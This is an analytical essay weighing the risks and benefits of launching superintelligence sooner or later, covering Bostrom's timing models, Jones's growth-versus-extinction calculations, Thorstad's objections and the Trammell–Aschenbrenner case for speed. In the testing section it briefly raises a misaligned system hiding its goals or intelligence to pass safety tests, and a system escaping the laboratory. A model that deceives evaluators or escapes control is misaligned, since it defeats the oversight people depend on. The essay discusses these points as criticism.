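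*Astronomical Waste* has nonetheless become associated with caution about AI. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the EA Forum, describes *Astronomical Waste* as the intellectual foundation for judging AI by a different standard from housing, medicine or even war. *Astronomical Waste* does support a different standard for anything that could cause extinction, but it supports slower development only when combined with evidence that slower development is safer.

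Bostrom's figure of ten million years is misleading as practical advice because other dangers continue during a delay. Ord's estimate of natural risk works out at about one in a million a year. Over ten million years, that risk alone would leave humanity with about one chance in 22,000 of surviving. If settlement would end the natural risk, one percentage point of safety is worth at most about 10,000 years of waiting. If nuclear war, pandemics and everything else that settlement would end add up to 0.1% a year, that percentage point is worth about ten years, which is still a long time in AI development.

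So on the impersonal view, developers don't have to wait until the risk is zero. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, another EA Forum post, finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though it describes any such number as very speculative. Bostrom had planned to work out the best timing on the impersonal view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, his recent paper about existing people, but left that for later work, which he says "might never get done".

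### Does progress bring the end closer?

Bostrom's formula assumes that the end comes at a fixed time, because stars burn out on the same schedule whatever people do. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) considers what happens if the end depends on progress.

Suppose humanity has five years left and life improves steadily, so that the years are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 15. A burst of progress then moves everything a year ahead. If the end date stays the same, the years are worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the total rises to 20. But if humanity is heading for an invention that will kill everyone, progress brings that forward by a year too. The years are then worth 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the total falls to 14 because humanity skips the first year without gaining a later one.

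Progress can bring some ends closer, such as nuclear war or running out of resources, while others, such as the death of the Sun or a large asteroid, have a fixed date. Ord does not say which kind is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He objects that historians and economists who praise it have shown that life got better, which is no evidence about whether the end is also getting nearer. Economists often avoid the problem by assuming an infinite future or by giving later lives less weight.

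An advocate of speed could reply that progress also protects people, for example by helping them deflect asteroids. Ord would welcome a sound version of this argument, but he points out that natural risks are small and that progress seems to have created larger ones. He thinks it may sometimes be better to advance some kinds of progress ahead of others, suggesting moral and institutional progress, and he raises the possibility of delaying technology. For AI, this would favour putting alignment research ahead of work that makes systems more powerful.

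If superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone whenever it arrived, slowing down would give humanity more years on Earth without sacrificing any future in space, since humanity would never have settled there. The case for speed is therefore weaker under Ord's argument than under Bostrom's formula, in which a delay always loses at least a little value.

### What if the danger never passes?

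Thorstad mainly disputes the size of the potential gain. Bostrom imagines that humanity gets past a dangerous moment and then flourishes for a billion years, but Thorstad asks what happens if the danger continues.

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − 0.2)/0.2, or four. Removing all of this century's risk, while leaving later risk unchanged, adds 20 percentage points to the chance of surviving this century. Survival gives five centuries on average, this one and the four expected after it, so the gain is 0.2 × 5, or one century. If the risk were 0.1% per century, the gain would be 0.001 × 1,000, which is also one century. An extra century of human life is very valuable, but far less so than a billion years.

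Cutting this century's risk is worth more if later centuries are more valuable than this one. The table gives Thorstad's figures for the value of cutting that risk by a tenth, measured in centuries as valuable as the present one. The last row fits interstellar settlement, because settlers who spread in every direction at a steady speed fill a volume that grows with the cube of time.

| How value grows | 20% risk per century | 2% risk per century | 0.2% risk per century |
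|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | about 75 million |

Even with settlement on this scale, high risk in every century keeps the value modest. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time.

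This objection also weakens the case for speed. If humanity can expect to last only about 500 years, it has little chance of filling a supercluster, so the prospect of getting there sooner is no reason to take risks today. With T cut to 500 years in Bostrom's formula, one percentage point of safety is worth about five years of delay. The distant future would then matter much less to the case for either speed or caution, and the interests of people alive now would matter more.

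Many people who worry about extinction reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will later fall. If the risk were 20% a century for two centuries and only 0.01% a century from then on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 160 centuries, even if later centuries were no more valuable than this one. If the dangerous period lasted twenty centuries, the same cut would be worth three centuries. Thorstad sees no good evidence that the danger will be both brief and followed by such safety, and he thinks appeals to humanity's growing wisdom lack detail.

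A second reply, in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, is that nobody knows enough to rule out a long future. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who considers it overconfident to put the chance of surviving for a billion years either very high or very low. Even a 1% chance of a safe future lasting ten million centuries adds 100,000 centuries to the expected future. I think this reply answers the claim that the stakes are small, but it shows only that they might be large and doesn't estimate how much anyone can do about them. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that correcting three common errors brings the value of reducing existential risk well below the leading estimates.

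Thorstad's main argument also leaves out the possibility that matters most here, which is that AI might end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. He mentions this but sets it aside as too complicated for one paper. People who expect superintelligence to make the future safe therefore have an answer to him, but they also have a strong reason to get its alignment right, because on their view everything afterwards depends on it.

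### A large future could be a bad one

Bostrom assumes that the settlers' lives would be good. He calls this a weak assumption, since most people think that even present lives are generally worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least decent conditions. But it might not do so. If a future had an 80% chance of being worth +1 and a 20% chance of being worth −5, its expected value would be −0.2, and reaching it sooner would be no benefit. Risks of suffering on an astronomical scale are known as s-risks.

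Humanity could also survive but have a mediocre future. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing the risk would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as feasible without changing the risk would give an 80% chance of gaining the other 90%, an expected gain of 72%. Raising the quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk.

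The comparison depends on the figure of 10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) acknowledge in *No Easy Eutopia* that if most futures in which humanity survives would be close to the best, survival matters more and improvement less. A low percentage can also sound bleaker than it is. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse points out that our own world with all its harms removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. MacAskill isn't sure that people today can do much to improve the far future, and he regards this doubt as the strongest argument against making improving it a priority.

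Still, improving quality can justify a delay, just as improving safety can. By Bostrom's formula, a delay that raised the expected quality from 10% to 11% would be worthwhile if it lasted less than about 90 million years, ignoring other dangers. MacAskill's suggestions include preventing a small group from gaining too much power and deciding who may claim resources in space and what rights digital beings should have. Such decisions would be much harder to change once self-copying probes were on their way. But a slowdown wouldn't settle any of these issues by itself, and one that left superintelligence in the hands of a few governments could concentrate power further.

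### Tiny chances of vast value

Suppose humanity has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ever settling the supercluster. The expected number of people there is still 10²³ ÷ 10¹², or 100 billion, and one percentage point of that is a billion. In the earlier example, this would outweigh the 100 million people whom faster AI could save. Many people will conclude that the reasoning has gone wrong.

The problem is harder to avoid than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying woman who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability to 99.9% of its previous value. Every trade looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them her ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years has less than a 1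 in 10²¹ chance of working, and she dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unattractive implications. Reckless theories imply that we should give up any certain good for a minute chance of something vast enough. Timid theories imply that we should sometimes refuse a slight drop in probability, however much larger the reward becomes. Other theories imply that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

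The usual way to be timid is to put an upper limit on total value, so that beyond some point more happy lives add almost nothing. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) argues that this has absurd results. The value that new lives add would depend on how much good already exists, so a discovery about how happy the ancient Egyptians were could change what people should do today. He also distrusts the intuition against long shots, because people judge small probabilities poorly. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-a-hundred chance of error as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance.

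His own position is also hard to accept. It implies that $2,000 that would certainly save one person from malaria should instead go to research with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. It also gives no steady guidance on AI. Russell (2021) explains in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that the same principle covers disasters, so a tiny chance of filling the galaxies with suffering could outweigh everything else. But somebody else could always imagine a tiny chance that delay would cause something worse.

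The case for caution doesn't have to rely on tiny probabilities. If slower development would lower the risk of extinction by a percentage point, that is an ordinary probability, of the kind governments deal with when they regulate dams or reactors. Petra Kosonen argues, according to a summary of her work on tiny probabilities, that the far future can remain important even for people who ignore very small chances. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a particular policy would achieve that reduction. If the policy actually lowered the risk by one in a trillion, the size of the supercluster would be a poor reason to adopt it.

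### Caution that never ends

If a delay uses up all the available time, t equals T and the formula gives zero. A permanent halt to all progress towards settling space would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, however pleasant life on Earth remained.

Suppose that going ahead now gives humanity a 90% chance of a long and good future, and that a pause would raise this to 95% if it eventually ended. If there is a 10% chance that the pause never ends, the overall chance falls to 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%, and going ahead is better. If the chance of a permanent pause is 2%, the overall chance is about 93% and pausing is better. The two options are equal when the chance of a permanent pause is a little over 5%. For people who count all future lives, the prospect of interstellar settlement therefore strengthens the case for caution with AI, provided that the caution lowers the risk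 and people can later lift it.

A ban on superintelligence would not necessarily prevent people from settling space. If they could do it with less powerful AI after 5,000 more years of work, humanity would lose five millionths of the future value in Bostrom's argument to the delay, although people would have to survive every other danger in the meantime. If settling space required superintelligence, humanity would lose nearly all of that value under a permanent ban.

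## How much risk would people alive today have reason to accept?

People who give no weight to future generations could still want superintelligence soon, because it might make them much richer or let them live much longer. Under most standard economic assumptions, greater wealth alone justifies a risk of only a few percent, but the prospect of a longer life can justify a far larger one.

### Growth against extinction

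In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI technology that would raise economic growth from 2% a year to 10%. Living standards would then double about every seven years instead of every 35. But switching it on would carry a one-time chance of killing everyone. Jones calculates how high that chance could be before people should refuse to use the technology.

To compare money with survival, Jones needs a dollar value for a year of life. Economists infer one from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, and for the United States it is around $250,000. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.

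He also needs to know how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. The value of a year of life is then

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, death has a value of zero, and the constant ū is set so that a year of life at today's average is worth 6.

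When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds about 0.69 to the value of a year, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. The first doubling then adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. All possible doublings together add less than 1, because utility is bounded at 7 and a year at average American consumption is already worth 6.

In Jones's main example, each year counts about 2% less than the one before, half because people have a 1% chance of dying of ordinary causes each year and half because of discounting. With γ at 2, the value of all future years adds up to 325 with ordinary growth and 341.7 with rapid growth. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of surviving it is more than 325/341.7, so people should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. With log utility, the totals are 350 and 550, and the limit rises to about 36%. Jones reports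 35% because he sets γ at 1.01. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking in each of his cases.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth at once | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The table includes a column for infinite wealth because some economists think self-improving AI could make growth accelerate without limit. With γ at 2, infinite wealth raises the value of a year only from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain anyway. With log utility, infinite wealth would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer a higher γ.

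Halving the death rate makes a much bigger difference, because in Jones's example it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Apart from discounting, a second century of life is worth nearly as much as the first, while a second fortune is worth much less than the first. Jones explains this by saying that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units".

His figures cover people born later as well as people alive today. But they would be the same if he counted only people alive today and those people discounted the future at 1% a year.

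Jones also treats the danger from AI as a state risk. In his example, consumption grows by 10% a year, and each year carries a 1% risk of extinction. People should stop when a year of life becomes worth ten times their annual consumption, because from then on a 1% chance of losing everything outweighs 10% extra consumption. With log utility, they should go on for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times as rich and would have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% chance. If the risk were 2% a year, they should stop when a year of life is worth five times their annual consumption. For the average American it is already worth six times, so they shouldn't start, whatever their γ. Jones says he made up the yearly risks, and since doubling the risk changes the log-utility answer from 40 years to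 none, we can conclude little from the model without better estimates.

Poorer people have more to gain from growth. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth only two and a half times annual consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American. By the same formula, that person should run the AI with the 2% yearly risk for more than five years and accept a total risk of about 10%. Most people in the world are poorer than that, so a calculation based on American averages understates the risk they would have reason to accept for growth.

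If the benefit is only wealth, I think Jones's results favour caution. The AI researchers' median estimates of 5% and 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment are at or above the limit for anyone with a γ of 2 or 3, though the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction is well below it. Medical advances could change this conclusion entirely, and they are the main benefit in Bostrom's recent paper.

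### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom begins *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by comparing humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will soon be fatal. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day even without superintelligence.

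His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would have the same chance of dying each year as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

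(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom says he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. If superintelligence added only 20 years, bringing the total to 60, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67%.

Bostrom's result differs from Jones's partly because Bostrom assumes much better medicine. With γ at 2, putting Bostrom's two life expectancies into Jones's formula raises the highest acceptable risk to about 72%. Most of the remaining difference comes from discounting, since someone who cares less about the distant future values 1,400 years far less than 35 times as much as 40 years.

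The model also assumes that everybody receives the treatment. If only one person in ten received it, the average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit would fall to 77%. The model treats death as the worst possible outcome, so any chance of a future worse than death would lower the limit further.

### How long should people wait?

Few people are choosing between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while researchers make it safer. Waiting reduces the chance of disaster, but some people die before the launch. The best time to launch is

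t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- t* is the number of years to wait.
- p₀ is the chance that launching today would kill everyone.
- m₀ is the chance of dying each year without superintelligence. Bostrom uses 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the chance of dying each year after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
- r is the rate at which the risk falls. If safety research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g).
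- ln is the natural logarithm. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately.

Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If safety research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the expression comes to 0.72, so people should launch at once. If it removes 10% a year, they should wait about 9.4 years, when the risk will have fallen to about 19%. If it removes 50% a year, they should wait about 3.9 years, which leaves a risk of about 3%.

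A year-by-year comparison shows why. If people wait for the first year, 2.5% of them die, but half of those would have died in a failed launch anyway, so waiting adds 1.25 percentage points to the risk of death. Safety research that removes 1% of a 50% launch risk lowers it by only half a point, which is less than waiting adds. Research that removes 10% lowers it by five points, which makes the wait worthwhile. If research keeps removing 10% of the remaining risk each year, each further year removes less risk and adds more, because more of the people who die waiting would have survived the launch. When the launch risk reaches about 19%, another year would remove and add about two points each, so there is no longer a reason to wait.

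This is why both very slow and very fast progress shorten the wait. People die while hardly anything improves if progress is very slow, and researchers soon finish most of the work if it is very fast. With a starting risk of 50%, the wait is longest if research removes 7% or 8% of the risk each year, and even then it is just under ten years. Much longer waits require a much higher starting risk. At 95%, even progress of 1% a year justifies waiting about 31 years.

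I think the model overstates the harm of waiting. Its annual death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year among the world's eight billion people, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The model uses 2.5% to give an average of 40 more years of life, because it assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying in every year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old, so fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies. With a death rate of 0.8%, the 9.4-year wait becomes about 19 years. Allowing for today's population to age and die at a higher rate reduces it slightly, to between 15 and 20 years, by which time the risk would be below 10%. That is far shorter than a permanent ban, but about as long as the pause many advocates have in mind.

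### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

People may care less about years far in the future, expect life after superintelligence to be better, or value their first extra century more than their tenth. Bostrom adds these assumptions to the model one at a time. The table shows the best length of wait when the risk starts at 50%, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. All rows except the first come from the appendices of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

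| Assumption | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

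Discounting future years can make people either more or less cautious. It favours caution by reducing the value of a longer life. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. But if life after the launch would be far better than life now, discounting also gives people a reason to hurry, because they want the better life soon.

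The last row accounts for the fact that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. Bostrom uses a coefficient of 0.26, based on studies of how people value length of life. Someone with that coefficient, and no discounting, would want at least a 60% chance of winning before taking the bet. The coefficient is the same kind of measure as Jones's γ, but it applies to years of life instead of money. A coefficient of 2, which Jones uses for money, would make people extremely reluctant to gamble for extra centuries. The lower figure is reasonable if people have described their preferences accurately, but the studies covered ordinary lifespans, and nobody has experience of choosing between one century and fourteen.

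If safety research is making rapid progress (the last column), people with quite different attitudes to the future should agree on a wait of three or four years. If it is making hardly any (the first column), the answer depends mostly on their attitudes, and ranges from launching at once to waiting for 29 years.

### Old, sick and poor

No single launch date would suit everybody. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone who expects to live another ten years should want to wait about four months, and someone who expects to live another sixty should want to wait nearly 13 years. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

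Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because it gives more weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have the most reason to hurry. He considers the reply that a person who has reached seventy has already had a full life, so the young deserve priority and the launch should come much later. He thinks this confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites Tsevat and colleagues, who in 1998 asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up at most a month.

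That is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence that they would risk everyone else's life to do so, since many of them have grandchildren. Bostrom answers that younger people also love their parents and grandparents, and that the two kinds of concern might roughly cancel out.

### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

The models so far assume that people could launch superintelligence today and that research makes it safer at a steady pace. A later model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* divides the time before launch into two phases. The first lasts until developers have a system capable enough to launch, and the second is any pause before they launch it. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of the second phase, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks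 or months, fast progress for about a year, slower progress for several years, and very little after that.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 40% when the system is ready. Six months of research lowers the risk to 20%, and another year lowers it to about 13%. After that, research removes only 5% of the remaining risk each year. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, the deaths during the first six months of waiting are equivalent to about one percentage point of risk, while the research lowers the risk by twenty points. Deaths in the following year are equivalent to about two points, and the risk falls by almost seven. In a further year, deaths would again be equivalent to about two points, but the risk would fall by less than one, so the best pause is 18 months.

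The same numbers support Bostrom's preference for speed in the first phase. If research at that stage also removes 5% of the risk each year, a year's delay before the system is ready would lower the final risk from 13% by less than one percentage point, while the loss from deaths during that year would again be about two points. He summarises his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to a capable system and then take care over releasing it. But with the real death rate of 0.8%, the loss from an extra year in the first phase would be about 0.7 of a point, roughly equal to the gain. This correction leaves the argument for a careful pause at the end strong, but makes the argument for speed in the first phase much weaker.

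A final model adds tests. When the system is ready, people consider it equally likely that the risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They run a test whenever research has removed another fifth of the risk, and the chance that the system fails equals the risk at that moment. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. People should lower their estimate to about 24% if the system passes and raise it to about 64% if it fails. The best plan is then to launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones, instead of fixing a date in advance. In most of Bostrom's cases this means launching within a year or two, unless the system starts out very dangerous.

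Both of these models depend on a capable system being safe to keep and study. If it could escape from the laboratory, some of the risk would begin before any launch, and a long pause would increase that risk. The tests also have to reveal how dangerous a system is. In Bostrom's model the most dangerous systems fail tests most often, but Haggstrom points out, in a criticism of Amodei, that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its goals or its intelligence. A system that did this well would pass every test, and each pass would make people more confident in it. Bostrom acknowledges that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to base their decisions on the results.

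If AI just short of superintelligence makes pandemics or wars more likely, people die at a higher rate during the pause, so the pause should be shorter. For people alive today, a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is about a tenth as bad as extinction, so smaller disasters count in proportion to the deaths they cause, whether they result from pausing or from going ahead.

### Objections to counting only existing people

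The 97% figure has attracted the most criticism. In one objection, people can launch a superintelligence that is certain to kill 97% of humanity and let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be the same as in Bostrom's gamble at 97%, but nearly everyone would find the proposal monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should prefer it to the gamble, because some people would be certain to survive.

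Bostrom replies that he never meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below that. His simplest model leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years, among other things. He also says that killing part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. This answers the objection to 97%, but the later models have a milder form of the same problem, since launching with a 19% risk means an expected 1.5 billion deaths. Jones acknowledges the issue in his own work, where a 10% chance of extinction counts the same as the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people would be more cautious about extinction.

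A second group of critics rejects the assumption that only existing people matter. Haggstrom says that he is an existing person who cares about future generations, and that Bostrom's analysis leaves this concern out. Others have said that Bostrom's conclusion follows without the mathematics once he assumes that people should gamble for their own survival and that only AI can provide it.

Even a modest concern for later generations changes the results a great deal. If the initial risk is again 50% and falls by 10% a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait almost 20 years in Bostrom's timing model, instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%. They could wait this much longer because life expectancy declines only slowly just after the date that maximises it, while the risk keeps falling.

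Bostrom replies that the person-affecting view is only part of his position. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which different ethical theories are represented, and he thinks it useful to work out what each theory implies. He points out that his earlier work did this for the impersonal view. He also argues that governments behave more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever live. His critics accept this but say that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any. I think they are right, so his figures describe only one consideration among several. Using them to decide when to launch would leave out the existence of future people, which most people alive today seem to want.

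Consent is a separate problem. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* observed that in the surgery comparison, a planner decides on the operation without regard to the patient's wishes. Haggstrom, who wants a solid majority of humanity to agree first, complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. He also rejects the possible defence that people who refuse the gamble misunderstand their own interests, because he can't support that kind of paternalism when everybody's lives are at stake. A supporter of speed could answer that nobody has asked the dying whether they consent to a delay. This is a fair point, but it supports asking everyone rather than letting a few companies decide.

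Defenders of the paper find its critics' ethics more troubling. They argue that if 10²³ possible people count equally with the living, the eight billion who exist become negligible by comparison, and almost any sacrifice of them could be justified. They also argue that a government that delays a cure through regulation harms the patients who die without it, much as a gunman would by stopping a surgeon from operating. Opponents reply that the disease kills the patients, and that failing to speed up a cure isn't the same as causing the illness. The surgeon comparison also assumes that the operation endangers only the person who needs it, whereas launching the AI would endanger everybody, including people who are young and well. One defender who uses the comparison concedes that his support for speed depends largely on the risk being low, so much of this dispute depends on how high the risk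 is.

Haggstrom suspects that Bostrom has left himself room to argue for haste and later say he was only exploring one point of view. Bostrom does state that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", partly because a badly designed pause could backfire and partly because nobody controls the timing. The disclaimer is genuine, but a slogan about moving swiftly is easier to remember, so Haggstrom's worry about how policymakers might use the paper is reasonable.

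### The benefits come from medicine

Bostrom's calculations do not include space colonisation. Nearly all of the benefit is longer and healthier life on Earth, and on the person-affecting view a city on Mars could add very little to it. Suppose a million existing people moved there and their remaining lives became twice as good as they would have been on Earth. Their total gain would equal the value of a million people's remaining lives on Earth, which is one eight-thousandth of what everyone alive would lose from extinction. The city would therefore justify an extra extinction risk of about 0.01%. If superintelligence extended life to 1,400 years, some people alive today might travel to other stars, but they would have centuries to arrange it and would not need to take risks now to get there a decade sooner.

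The case depends on medicine, so it is weaker if people can get the medicine in some other way. AI designed for biology might slow ageing without being able to run the world, and ordinary research might make progress too. Bostrom agrees that this would change the timing. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years, since the delay would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait does now. He says that such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. His critics think this is the largest gap in the paper, because he models the progress of safety research in great detail, and such a breakthrough could greatly reduce the number of deaths caused by waiting.

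Patients who are dying now can't count on that breakthrough, or on superintelligence producing a cure in time. New treatments need trials and factories, so Bostrom expects that near-superintelligent AI would take a while to reduce death rates. In his simple models, however, there is no such delay, and everyone's chance of dying falls as soon as a launch succeeds. If treatments took ten years to reach most people, many of the oldest and sickest, who have the strongest reason to want an early launch, would die before benefiting.

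## Could faster development make humanity safer?

Nuclear weapons could kill billions of people this year whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. If faster AI development ended such dangers sooner, it could lower the total risk of catastrophe even though AI adds its own risk. AI might get the world through a dangerous stage of technology faster, protect people from pandemics, asteroids and war, or help them settle a second planet.

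### Less time in danger

The most careful argument for speed comes from *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm. They object that economists tend to compare risky progress with a standstill they assume is perfectly safe, although existing technologies could already destroy the world.

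If people face a state risk of 1% a year until a new technology makes them safe, getting there in five years instead of ten cuts the total risk from 9.6% to 4.9%. If introducing the technology also carries a transition risk of 5% at either speed, the total is 9.7% over five years and 14.1% over ten, so the faster route is still safer.

The general formula adds up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

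X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Each level of technology A carries a yearly risk δ(A). If technology advances at speed Ȧ, the world spends time 1/Ȧ at each level. The cumulative risk is X, and the chance of surviving it is e^(−X). Doubling the speed at every level halves X, though the yearly risk may still climb because the world reaches dangerous levels sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same tradeoff in an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, where faster growth brings larger yearly risks but fewer years of them.

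By this formula, a permanent standstill ends in catastrophe unless existing technology is perfectly safe. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that throws the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

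Stopping one technology doesn't stop the others, either. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an online post, takes an example from the writer Lewis Anslow. Opponents of nuclear power ended up with more coal, which they hadn't asked for, because demand for energy kept growing. Similarly, pausing AI is more dangerous than it looks if biologists keep finding easier ways to engineer viruses while nobody builds the AI that might detect an outbreak.

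The higher the yearly risk that humanity causes an existential catastrophe, the more a delay must reduce the risk from superintelligence to be worthwhile. In an illustration in the 2024 paper, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never causing such a catastrophe. Leaping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 of a percentage point. At that yearly risk, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from superintelligence by more than about one percentage point. If the yearly risk is 1%, the delay would have to cut a 10% risk from superintelligence to about 0.5%.

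Protection also has to speed up along with the danger. Suppose a weapon stops being a threat when a treaty takes effect in 2040. If scientists invent it in 2035, the world spends five years at risk, and a 1% risk each year adds up to 4.9%. If faster research produces it in 2030, the world spends ten years at risk, and the total rises to 9.6%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this point. Their result applies when everything that affects the risk speeds up, and they construct a case in which technology speeds up, safety policy improves on its own timetable, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Pethokoukis applies their argument to AI in *Faster, Please!*, but the argument works there only if treaties, laws and safety methods speed up as much as AI does.

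### Richer societies buy more safety

The formula doesn't imply that technology will ever become safe, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect that it will. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Economists have proposed a similar pattern for pollution, called the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people can afford to reduce it. The risk of existential catastrophe might rise and fall in the same way.

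In the 2024 model, the yearly risk is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

Here A is the most that people could consume with current technology, and x is the share of it they consume. They give up the rest for safety, including the income they forgo when governments ban dangerous products. The illustration sets α to 1 and β to 2. If technology doubles what people can consume and they consume all of it, the yearly risk doubles. If they keep their old standard of living and spend the whole gain on safety, x falls to a half and the risk halves, because 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2.

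A planner who weighs consumption against survival spends nothing on safety at first and then more and more. If γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, is above 1, the yearly risk eventually falls fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting. Faster growth then also helps because society becomes rich and careful sooner, and because people who expect a better future take more care to protect it now. Aschenbrenner makes the claim more boldly in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, writing that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

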